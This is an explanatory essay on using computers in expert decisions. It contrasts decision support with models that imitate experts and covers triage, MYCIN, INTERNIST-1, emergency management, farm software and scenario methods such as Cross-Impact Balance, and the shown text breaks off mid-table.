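# Human-in-the-loop decision support and direct modelling of expert judgement

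## Two ways to use a computer in an expert's decision

A computer can contribute in two main ways to decisions that depend on expert judgement, such as those made by doctors, judges, social workers and military officers. In decision support, a system informs, structures or criticises a decision that a person still makes. In direct modelling of expert judgement, researchers build a model to give the answer that a particular expert or group of experts would give. Researchers have argued since the 1950s over how much of an expert's work a formula can do, and the argument now extends to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

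Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is a useful example because researchers have tried both approaches on it. Suppose three patients are waiting in an emergency department and the doctor can start with only one. One is a 70-year-old man with chest pain, another is a 30-year-old woman with pneumonia and a history of asthma, and the third is a drunk driver bleeding from a crash he caused. In many hospitals, staff would rate each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent) that reflects how sick patients are and how much of the department's resources they will probably need.

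### Three systems for one doctor

A decision support system would show the three patients' pulse, blood pressure and medical history on one screen, next to the list of free beds, and might flag an oxygen reading that the doctor had overlooked, but she would still make the choice. Sol (1983), in *Processes and Tools for Decision Support*, reports that an international working group founded in 1981 defined the subject as situations where the "computer can support and enhance human judgement" in tasks that nobody can fully specify in advance. In this case, for example, nobody specified whether the driver should wait because the crash was his fault.

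A judgement model would predict which patient this doctor would take first. Its builders need a record of her past decisions, or of her answers to made-up cases, but they don't need to know how any patient fared. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment on this principle. McVay, de Visser and colleagues write in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* that its aim is to "set AI to the way that a particular expert would decide".

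An outcome model would learn from what happened to earlier patients to predict which patient will die without treatment, regardless of the doctor's opinion.

The last two systems could print the same ranking of three names, and the doctor could not tell from the printout which system she had. Both take in cues, which are pieces of information about a case, such as age or heart rate. The judgement model relates the cues to a person's choice, while the outcome model relates them to an event. Psychologists formalised this pairing as the lens model, which *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) summarises.

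The standard of a right answer also changes, because a model of expert judgement is scored by its agreement with the expert. A model that correctly identified a heart attack the physician had missed would therefore score lower. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to seven language models, though none had been trained on the physicians in the study. It gave each model the triage notes of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki and measured agreement with the severity level the physicians had assigned. DeepSeek came closest, with a weighted kappa of 0.467, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These were models of 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

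Raita, Goto and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models*, compared their models' predictions with those of the same severity scale, rather than treating the staff's level as the correct answer, as in Thessaloniki. The team took 135,470 adult visits to American emergency departments, trained models on 70% of them, and predicted which of the remaining patients would go straight to intensive care or die in hospital. Of the 823 who did, about half had a severity level of 3, 4 or 5, the less urgent end of the scale. The best model had an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome ranks above one who did not) of 0.86, against 0.74 for the severity level alone, but it also raised more false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to the staff, because the severity scale also covers expected use of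 resources and its designers never meant it purely as a forecast of death. Admission to intensive care is also a doctor's decision, so the outcome itself partly reflects expert judgement.

### When the two models disagree

For the woman with asthma, the choice of model could be fatal. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's methods produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them directly to intensive care and the care worked so well. An outcome model fitted to those records would rank the woman as safe to send home, whereas a judgement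 model fitted to the same hospitals' decisions would correctly recommend intensive care.

A line of probability shows how this happens. For patients with a given set of cues:

P(death) = P(treated) × P(death if treated) + P(untreated) × P(death if untreated)

An ordinary outcome model estimates the overall risk of death, with treated and untreated patients combined. A judgement model estimates P(treated), which is how often doctors treat such patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors treat 95% of asthmatics intensively, that 5% of those treated die, and that 40% of the untreated die. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40, or just under 7%. About 11% of all pneumonia patients died in the records that Caruana and colleagues analysed, so these asthmatics would look safer than average, even though their risk without intensive treatment is 40%.

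The doctor wants that last figure. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call the left-hand side the risk "under current care" and argue that it cannot be used to predict what will happen if care changes. Adding treatment to the model as another cue does not solve this problem. They cite a New Zealand model, built on the records of more than 400,000 people, that puts the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11% for a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. If the entry is changed to "no medication", her predicted risk falls to 8%. This is not a reason to stop her tablets. The predicted risk probably falls because earlier high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also damaged patients' health. To estimate the risk without treatment, researchers need a randomised trial or causal inference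 methods, which adjust for the reasons why some people got the treatment. The outcome model in the triage example is therefore harder to build than most models that hospitals could buy or copy from a journal.

Training a model on experts' decisions also carries risks, because the model can repeat their mistakes. Raita and colleagues found hundreds of gravely ill patients at the less urgent levels, and a model that accurately reproduced the staff's decisions would put them there again. Sometimes neither the experts' decisions nor the recorded outcomes match the real aim. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child-abuse hotline whose workers decide which calls deserve a home visit. The models in use there predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. A child can be in danger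 without being removed, because a visit or other help for the family may reduce the risk, and the team found cases that the workers treated as high-risk and the outcome model did not. They propose learning from the workers' decisions where the workers appear to agree and from outcomes elsewhere. They state openly that this assumes agreement signals correctness, although agreement may come from a shared bias.

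### How much the computer does

Whatever kind of system the hospital buys, someone must decide how far to let it act. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. In a looser arrangement, the system's decision takes effect unless a person intervenes. Under full automation, no person takes part.

According to MITRE, an American research organisation, Endsley and Kiris proposed a finer scale in 1995, with five levels. Between no automation and full automation are decision support (the system suggests, the human decides and acts), "consensual" AI (the system decides and acts, with the human's agreement) and "monitored" AI (the human can only veto). In the emergency department, the consensual version would name the next patient and wait for the doctor to press a button. The monitored version would call the patient in unless the doctor objected. The doctor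 is in the loop in the consensual version, though Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* that such approval can become nominal.

A single scale of automation levels hides the fact that different parts of a decision can be automated to different degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A hospital might automate the first almost completely, with monitors that record every heartbeat, and the second partly, with a risk score for each patient. It could leave the third to a doctor and the fourth to a porter. Another hospital might let software choose the next patient while a nurse still types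 in the vital signs by hand. It would be hard to compare triage at the two hospitals using one overall level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it, so a doctor who is given risk scores has a somewhat different job than before.

The kind of system and the degree of automation are separate choices. A hospital could show the doctor the answer from a judgement model or an outcome model as a second opinion, making the model part of decision support, or it could let either model run unattended. Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence* reports that DARPA's Matt Turek thinks In the Moment would serve both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a human can override.

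### Two uses of scenarios

Both camps call their invented situations scenarios, which causes some confusion. A planning scenario describes a course of future events against which people weigh their options. The managers of the emergency department might imagine a winter in which influenza fills every bed by January, then ask whether they would regret having closed a ward. The scenario has succeeded if they think better afterwards. People have long wanted computers to help with this kind of thinking. A contributor to the volume that Sol edited proposed systems to help managers build scenarios and define problems.

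A test scenario is a made-up case that researchers give to an expert or a model to record what they would decide. Some scenarios have an agreed answer, so they can be used to measure competence. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 urological emergency scenarios, some with misleading cues, to measure the accuracy of six language models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of respiratory cases, 77.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers matched the urgency level the researchers had set beforehand.

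Other test scenarios have no agreed answer, and researchers use them to learn how a decision-maker tends to choose. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published 62 of these for medical triage in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Cognitive scientists wrote each one so that the choice would reveal a high or low level of one of six decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how a person decides. Risk aversion is a preference for actions whose results vary less, even if the average result is worse. Moral desert is the tendency to favour patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries, and a doctor who scores high on it might treat a drunk driver last. The others are fairness, utilitarianism, a preference for following protocol, and a preference for staying with the current patient. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a scenario of this kind in which a thief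 has the more serious injuries. With no attribute specified, the software chose to treat the thief first and cited the injuries.

DARPA (2022) planned to give triage scenarios to both human and algorithmic decision-makers. Using scenarios to measure decision-making requires checking that the answers reflect how people behave. McVay and colleagues report that people's answers to such assessments predicted their behaviour in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties. This is encouraging, though virtual reality still differs from a real emergency such as a road accident.

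### Two positions and four questions

People who favour assistance want the expert to keep making the decision, with better information and perhaps a program that critiques her choices. They argue that a doctor can examine the patient and may notice something that never reached the database, and that a model imitating her would lose this information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) points out that no learning algorithm, however sophisticated, can be relied on to make up for information missing from its training data. Supporters also argue from responsibility. Luo and colleagues hold that humans must keep the final authority in clinical treatment and military operations, because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible consequences.

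People who favour direct modelling start from decisions that have no established right answer. DARPA (2025) says it is interested in difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, rather than in competence at a task. If no fact settles whether the driver should wait, the decision of a doctor whom others trust is a reasonable target, and a model of her could work where she cannot, such as on a battlefield with more wounded than medics. Turek, in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, accordingly treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system. Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they do. McVay and colleagues asked 64 military medical staff to choose between a model adjusted to match their own decisions and an unadjusted one, and they chose the adjusted model 85% of the time. This result shows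 which model people would delegate to, but not whether casualties would do better under it.

The two positions differ on four issues: capture, accuracy, division of cases and oversight. The first is whether a model can capture what an expert knows and values at all. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even experts may not converge on a consistent set of preferences, so there may be less to capture than the word "expertise" suggests.

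Simple formulas have often out-predicted experts in studies going back to Paul Meehl's in 1954, but *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that comparing their average accuracy is often the wrong test. An organisation needs to know whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm it could deploy, and a person who is less accurate than the algorithm on average might still do that.

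Dividing cases between a computer and an expert becomes an option when each is good at something. Under deferral, a system decides some cases and passes the others to a person. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) defines the rule as a function of the cues that equals 0 when the model should answer and 1 when the expert should, with a cap on the share of cases sent to experts. The dispute is over whether anyone can find a rule that sends people the cases they decide better than the model does.

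Oversight is about how a person's ability to catch a mistake and her responsibility for it change once the computer has proposed an answer or acted on one.

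## The case for assisting the decision maker

People who favour assistance usually start from the kind of problem an expert faces. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make choices, placed decisions on a scale from programmed to nonprogrammed. Programmed decisions, such as reordering a stock part, recur so often that an organisation has worked out a definite procedure for them. Nonprogrammed decisions, such as buying a rival company, are new, hard to define, or so important that they deserve individual treatment.

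Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, turned Simon's scale into advice about what firms should use computers for. Companies had been installing computers for some fifteen years, yet managers made decisions much as before, because almost all the systems dealt with routine operations such as order entry. Gorry and Morton renamed the ends of the scale "structured" and "unstructured" and adopted Simon's three phases of a decision: noticing a problem (intelligence), working out possible actions (design) and picking one (choice). A decision is fully structured when someone can write rules for all three phases.

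Stock control is an example. A rule flags the problem when stock falls below a set level, and a standard formula supplies the answer:

Q = √(2DK/h)

Here Q is the number of units to order, D is yearly demand, K is the fixed cost of placing an order and h is the cost of storing one unit for a year. For example, if D is 1,000 units, K is $20 and h is $4, the formula gives an order of 100 units, and no manager needs to review it. When only some phases have rules, Gorry and Morton wanted the computer to handle those and the manager to do the rest. When no phase has rules, they thought a computer could offer little beyond data and useful ways of displaying it. McIntosh, Ascough and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental decision support systems (EDSS) development*, credit them with the concept of the decision support system.

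They expected the boundary to move. Reordering had once taken the skill of a well-paid middle manager, they noted, but by 1971 the formula did better than most people on standard items. They expected computers to take over other decisions too, but didn't fear for managers, since every solved problem would leave ten more. They even thought support systems would speed up the shift, because a designer has to study how a manager decides before building one, and most managers have never put their methods into words. Decision support therefore began with a partial attempt to model the expert.

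### A program that matched the specialists

Medical researchers were meanwhile building expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a Stanford team wrote in the 1970s. A doctor answered a series of questions about a patient with a serious infection, and the program recommended antibiotics. Its rules came from the experience of infectious disease specialists, supplemented by journals and hospital records. MYCIN was therefore closer to a judgement model than to an outcome model, although it pooled specialists' knowledge rather than copying any one doctor.

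An early trial of MYCIN was hard to interpret because the specialists who judged the program disagreed with one another and the trial was not blinded. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded trial, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who didn't know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients, using the same written summaries that the team entered into MYCIN. MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of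 them. They rated a prescription "acceptable" if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings out of 80 | Cases, out of 10, that most evaluators found acceptable | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
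| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but on ten cases it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to say that it performed at the level of the Stanford faculty. It also prescribed more selectively than the county hospital's doctors, who in six of the ten cases gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Even so, the evaluators rejected more than a third of MYCIN's prescriptions, partly because they disagreed among themselves about such hard cases. The use of written summaries probably also helped MYCIN, since nobody could learn more at the bedside.

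No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by its developers, explains why. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log in and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving, money was hard to find, and the developers preferred to fix flaws in the design by building a new system. By late 1978 they had stopped developing MYCIN, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge obsolete.

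MYCIN's developers expected doctors to reject it, so they never tried it in a clinic. Its failure shows that good advice isn't enough to get a program used, but it provides very little evidence about whether doctors mind a computer acting as the expert.

### From oracle to critic

A team at the University of Pittsburgh began INTERNIST-1, a program covering general internal medicine, in the early 1970s. The physician behind it was Jack Myers, whom other leading clinicians consulted on their hardest cases. His colleague Harry Pople had him think aloud while solving cases and built a program from the results. That program reasoned from the causes of disease and ran far too slowly, so the team abandoned it after a year and compiled disease profiles from the medical literature instead.

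*INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the later program on 19 published cases. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) calls the program's abilities impressive but lists serious gaps, including that it could not properly record how an illness had developed. Pain that begins around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever suggests appendicitis. If the patient had pain on the right and fever for a long time before the pain around the navel began, the history fits Crohn's disease. The program's entries for these two patients would differ only in whether the pain was "acute" or "chronic".

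A consultation with the diagnostic program took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into a vocabulary that eventually reached 5,000 standard findings, enter the findings, and watch while the program worked. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) attributed part of the poor acceptance of such systems to this ambitious model of diagnosis, in which the doctor brought a case to the program and waited for the answer. Miller recalls the team realising that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, yet the program made no use of what the doctor had already worked out.

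Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles but used them in a set of tools that answered within seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and get 135 ranked possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart lining. She could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings she hadn't seen, and what to check next.

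The Stanford group was moving in a similar direction with ONCOCIN, which helped doctors follow complicated chemotherapy plans. It entered limited use in a clinic in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes at the terminal instead of filling in a paper form, and could change the recommended dose. They complained that they had to give reasons even for trivial changes, such as rounding a dose to suit the size of a pill, so the team set a range within which they could change the dose without explanation. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* mentions in a footnote that researchers were also adapting ONCOCIN to criticise the doctor's own plan and to give advice only when she asked.

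In a critiquing system of this kind, the doctor decides on a plan first and the program then checks it for faults. She still does her own reasoning, and she doesn't have to read advice she already agrees with. But the program is no easier to build, because it needs some standard of a good plan to find faults in one. QMR relied on the same knowledge base as the oracle it replaced. The new role didn't guarantee users either. A company sold QMR in the 1990s, but sales eventually faltered, and Miller suspects that buyers had too little training. At demonstrations, capable doctors could not use it productively after a one-hour lecture.

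### The argument for a cognitive instrument

The most systematic argument against the expert system came from Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, in Vicente's *The Role of Information Technology in Emergency Management* (1987). Vicente was advising a project on computer support for industrial accidents. The project had chosen to give its system "intelligence" in the form of an expert system like MYCIN. He set out six levels of support, from passing messages between control centres to full automation, and placed expert systems at level five. He argued that the project's own requirements called only for level four, in which the system shows each person the information she needs and adapts it to the state of the emergency.

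Vicente's main objection concerned the role left to the user. Borrowing a distinction from Woods, Roth and Bennett, he described the usual expert system as a prosthesis, a replacement for something the person supposedly lacks. The user gathers data for the program and then accepts, rejects or modifies its solution. But real emergencies will always include situations that the program's designers did not foresee. The user must then use her own expertise to make up for the program's failure, having done only clerical work until that point. Vicente cited a case study in which users of a typical expert system got into difficulty when a problem lay outside the program's competence or somebody had made an error.

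He wanted a cognitive instrument instead, a tool that a competent person uses to solve the problem herself. If gas were leaking from a chemical plant, an expert system might prompt the user for the wind direction and recommend evacuating the northern suburbs. An instrument would show the gas cloud on a map and let the commander see what would happen if the wind turned or the northern road were blocked.

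Vicente also doubted that the necessary knowledge could be put into the system. Expert systems need an expert who has solved the same problem many times, and nobody has that experience of an accident that has just happened. The knowledge that does exist is spread across plant operators, emergency crews and officials, and some of it is about one another's intentions. For example, the commander may know from experience that a certain police chief promises more than he can deliver. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without having put it into words, so it is also hard for a system's builders to extract.

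Some of this case is out of date. Vicente objected that expert systems could not handle problems that required understanding ordinary English, which was true in 1987, but language models have removed that limit. He also conceded that an expert system might handle one part of the job, such as diagnosing a fault, and that the contrast between prosthesis and instrument was a simplification. The point about rescue is less dated, because it depends only on the system sometimes failing and a person having to take over.

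### Why farmers left the software alone

Unlike the MYCIN project, developers in agriculture released their decision support programs, but farmers mostly ignored them. *Involving Stakeholders in Agricultural Decision Support Systems*, by Rose, Parker and colleagues, reports disappointing uptake over at least two decades. It summarises McCown's proposed explanation from 2002 that farmers resist systems meant to replace their own way of deciding and are more likely to adopt systems presented as tools.

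Rose and colleagues interviewed 78 farmers and advisers in England and Wales and held five focus groups. Some of what they heard fits McCown's account. One Welsh livestock farmer with forty years' experience said he just laughed at academics fresh out of college who told him what to do. Other comments suggest that ease of use also matters. An adviser in Devon had taught 27 farmers to use a program for planning nitrogen fertiliser, and thought most of them had forgotten how it worked by the evening. He built his own version in a spreadsheet, asked farmers to try to break it, and reported that most could now learn it within ten minutes and return to it months later. Both programs helped with the same decision, so the difference was probably ease of use. But this is the adviser's own account of early trials, and it doesn't show wide adoption.

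The team also reviewed 34 papers on decision support systems in use, in farming and other fields, and counted the reasons for success or failure. Usability came up 34 times, fit with the user's task and routine 30 times, and clear benefits 22 times. Job security and status came up four times. The count suggests that people can ignore a program without feeling that it threatens their judgement. It doesn't refute McCown, because a system that replaces a farmer's way of deciding also fits badly with his routine.

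### Which reasons survive better models

These cases give five reasons for assisting the decision maker: the problem is ill-defined, they have information the system lacks, users accept help more readily than replacement, someone must be responsible, and people learn by doing the analysis themselves. More capable models do not affect all five reasons in the same way.

The original reason for assisting decision makers was that their problems were ill-defined. Pople used this reason to explain why doctors were slow to adopt diagnostic programs, arguing in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems* that the programs' builders had wrongly assumed the task was well structured. The reason weakens whenever someone finds a good procedure for a problem that was ill-defined only for lack of one, as happened with stock control. But people may also disagree about what the problem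 is. McIntosh and colleagues give the example of water scarcity, which one person blames on poor infrastructure, another on bad management and a third on wasteful consumers. A better model can help work out what follows from each view, but the residents would still have to agree on one. A supporter of direct modelling could reply that we can model the view of whichever official has the authority to decide. That works where one person's view is supposed to settle the matter, but much less well where the parties have to reach an agreement they will all keep.

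Another reason to assist decision makers is that they may have information the model lacks. Some of it is already recorded elsewhere. MYCIN's users, for example, would have had to retype laboratory results because nobody had connected two computers. Better links and models that read ordinary notes solve that kind of problem, but they do not supply what nobody has recorded, such as the commander's opinion of the police chief. She could tell the system her opinion, but that would make her an informant and leave the decision to the model. MYCIN worked roughly like this, and its developers regretted that a doctor who knew a crucial fact could not volunteer it and had to wait for the right question. A chatbot would let the commander mention a fact at any time, but she would still have to realise that it mattered, and she may only do so while working on the decision herself. This reason for assisting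 her therefore weakens as systems gain access to more information, but greater accuracy with the same information barely affects it.

Acceptance is the weakest of the five reasons for assisting, because users also neglect systems that only assist. McIntosh and colleagues reviewed 19 environmental decision support systems, most of them meant for messy problems. MODULUS, for example, was a tool to help people understand land degradation and compare policies. Its developers presented it to local government and other stakeholders, who discussed it but never used it in their work. ONCOCIN recommended treatments outright, and its developers found that it became more attractive once it also printed the doctor's progress notes. Convenience seems to matter at least as much as who makes the decision. As models become quicker and easier to use, acceptance will probably become a much weaker reason for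 only assisting.

However accurate a system is, somebody owes the patient an explanation when a treatment goes wrong. ONCOCIN's developers told doctors in training sessions that they remained the ultimate decision makers, and Vicente noted that some people would oppose giving a computer control even if full automation were possible. But a doctor who only types in data and approves the result holds the responsibility without the means to exercise it. If responsibility is the reason to keep her in charge, she must be able to inspect the basis of a recommendation. Vicente asked for this in case the project kept its expert system, and doctors in a Stanford survey ranked a program's ability to explain its reasoning above every other requirement. The more accurate the system, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake, so supporters of assistance have to say how much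 accuracy they would give up for an accountable person. The law may also give the doctor reasons to follow or ignore the system.

The last reason is that people can learn from doing the analysis themselves. Gorry and Morton thought that one role of a support system was to educate the manager. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent evidence from a program of the same name, in which a language model breaks documents into claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, and the user builds an argument from them. The model can propose additions, but they enter the argument only when the user accepts them. The team demonstrated the program to a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist, in sessions of about an hour each. The data analyst described working through documents as "my way of learning to understand" them and worried about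 losing control by handing the process over. The executive wanted AI to do "a lot of remembering, but not a lot of thinking". Participants were still willing to delegate searching, summarising and even a first draft of the argument's structure.

This evidence is thin. Vink and colleagues recruited the four through their own professional networks and call the study small and formative. They did not measure whether people who do the work themselves understand more or decide better, and people can easily mistake a familiar routine for a useful one. The history of INTERNIST-1 offers a little support. Doctors who only received the program's diagnoses would have missed the seminars on hundreds of diseases that were held to build its knowledge. Miller, who joined the project as a medical student, writes that these seminars significantly improved his medical education.

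If the effect is real, a more accurate model won't remove it, because a person can be given a correct answer and learn nothing from it. Users still don't have to do everything by hand. Vink and colleagues suggest separating tedious work from the work that helps people understand the material, and having the system propose a structure bit by bit so that the user stays involved. How much this matters depends on what the user has to do next. A shop manager who reorders screws loses little by not understanding the formula. The commander at the chemical plant needs to understand more, because there will be another decision to make in an hour, when the wind has changed and the system may be wrong.

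## How decision support came to rely on constructed scenarios

The commander at the chemical plant may have to choose between evacuating a suburb and telling people to stay indoors. A system that leaves the decision to her must show her what each option could lead to.

A smaller example helps with the arithmetic. Suppose a city's heating company has to replace an old coal plant and can buy either a gas plant or large heat pumps. With invented numbers, the heat pumps cost €50 million a year whatever happens, while the gas plant costs €40 million if the carbon price (the charge for emitting carbon dioxide) stays low and €70 million if it rises. If p is the probability of a high price, the average yearly cost of gas in millions is

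40(1 − p) + 70p = 40 + 30p

Gas is therefore cheaper on average when p is below one third. A program that chose for the company would need a value for p and a measure of how much the company minds a bad year. A decision support system can work without either. It shows the managers the low-price and high-price futures, and they decide which risk to take.

Most decisions depend on more than one uncertainty. Ten factors with three possible values each give 59,049 possible futures, too many for a manager to read through, so someone has to construct a few planning scenarios and leave out the rest. These scenarios give people something to work on in a support session. Simpson (1998) writes in *Supporting Decision Analysis* that such a session should leave people with a better grasp of the problem and of their own preferences, and that nobody should expect them simply to accept the model's solution.

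### From RAND to what-if models

Herman Kahn brought scenarios into planning in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wrote out, step by step, how a nuclear war might begin and what each side might do next. He had to invent these events because there were no records of nuclear wars to learn from. He and Anthony Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and to the points where someone must decide (cited in *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026).

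Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In the early 1970s they prepared scenarios ranging from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one in which no crisis came and growth continued. When the oil embargo began in October 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. Much of the method's reputation rests on this episode, although nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Since then, planners have often picked the two factors that seem most uncertain and combined them to get four scenarios.

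Computers let people calculate the consequences of a scenario instead of only describing them. A what-if model recalculates the results whenever the user changes an assumption. In *A return to decision support*, Matthews, Wardell-Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe one they built for the Scottish Government, which was considering how to redistribute support payments among farms. Users could, for example, replace a payment linked to animal numbers with a flat rate, and the tool would calculate and map the gain or loss for every farm business.

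The tool produced 356 charts and maps from five scenarios, far more than anyone could use. The team published 153 pages of selected results and took 15 slides to the main stakeholder board. Selecting results was harder than calculating them. The scoping and calculations took less than 16 weeks, but the team then spent more than 32 weeks trying to make the results usable in government. Government analysts made little use of the tool and did not return to it. Matthews and colleagues think the tool may not have matched the questions the analysts were getting, or the analysts may not have had time to learn it.

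### Rival accounts of a crime

Scenarios also help people make decisions about past events. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyPad*, note that lawyers, doctors and managers train their judgement on concrete cases. A detective goes further and constructs possible accounts of what happened. If police find a man hanged in his flat, he may have killed himself, been murdered by someone who staged a suicide, or died by accident. The detective has to decide what to look for next, and if she settles on suicide too early, she may never order the test that would have pointed to murder.

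In *Knowledge Based Crime Scenario Modelling* (2006), Jeroen Keppens and Burkhard Schafer described a decision support system they had designed for this problem. Crimes vary too much for anyone to store a complete list of scenarios, so their system stores component events and combines them into scenarios that could explain the evidence. For example, one component might be that a sedated person cannot resist, and another that a struggle leaves bruises. The investigator can then compare the scenarios and look for evidence that would distinguish between them, such as a sedative in the blood. The system doesn't identify a culprit or decide which scenario is true.

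*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) lets users explore legal arguments in a similar way. One of its examples is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball. A user can switch an assumption on or off and see which conclusions would change before confirming the edit. For instance, switching on an assumption about fairness changes the conclusion that the two men should split the proceeds from "absent" to "undecided". A language model can translate a user's plain English into a formal rule, but a separate logic program works out what follows, and no rule takes effect until the user approves it. People first had to write the 20 assumptions and 38 rules for the baseball case, just as somebody has to write the component events for the crime system, and neither program can construct a story from components it doesn't have.

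### How Cross-Impact Balance tests a scenario

Planners face a related problem when they combine factors, because some combinations make no sense. A scenario might pair a collapse in public support for climate policy with a government that keeps tightening it, and workshop participants could easily miss the conflict among a dozen other factors. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, worked out the basic idea of scoring how each development affects the others. They first used it in a game that an aluminium company gave away as a promotion.

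Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle at the University of Stuttgart later developed a version of cross-impact analysis called Cross-Impact Balance (CIB). ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group that maintains the method, reports in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* that researchers around the world now use it, typically for energy, climate and sustainability. They draw on experts, stakeholders, the literature or a mixture of these.

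The heating company could use CIB to construct its scenarios. Its experts would first choose the factors that matter, called descriptors, which here are the carbon price and public acceptance of climate policy. They would then give each descriptor possible states, in this case high and low. Next they would score how each state of one descriptor affects each state of the other, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports).

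Suppose the experts believe that high acceptance lets the government raise the price and low acceptance forces it down. They also believe that a high price makes people angry and lowers acceptance, while a low price raises it. They might give these scores:

| If this is the case | High price | Low price | High acceptance | Low acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High acceptance | +2 | −2 | | |
| Low acceptance | −2 | +2 | | |
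| High price | | | −2 | +2 |
| Low price | | | +2 | −2 |

The computer then takes each possible scenario and adds up the scores that every state receives from the other descriptors. In the notation of Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, the impact sum for state l of descriptor j in scenario z is

θ<sub>j,l</sub>(z) = Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> C<sub>i→j</sub>(z<sub>i</sub>, l)

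where z<sub>i</sub> is the state of descriptor i in the scenario and C is the experts' score for its effect on state l. A scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor, the state it contains has the highest sum of all that descriptor's states. Ties count as passes.

With two descriptors, each sum contains only one score. Take the scenario with a high price and high acceptance. High acceptance gives the high price +2 and the low price −2, so the price passes. But the high price gives high acceptance −2 and low acceptance +2, so acceptance fails and the scenario is inconsistent. The other three fail too:

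| Scenario | Sum for its price | Sum for its acceptance | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price, high acceptance | +2 | −2 | No |
| High price, low acceptance | −2 | +2 | No |
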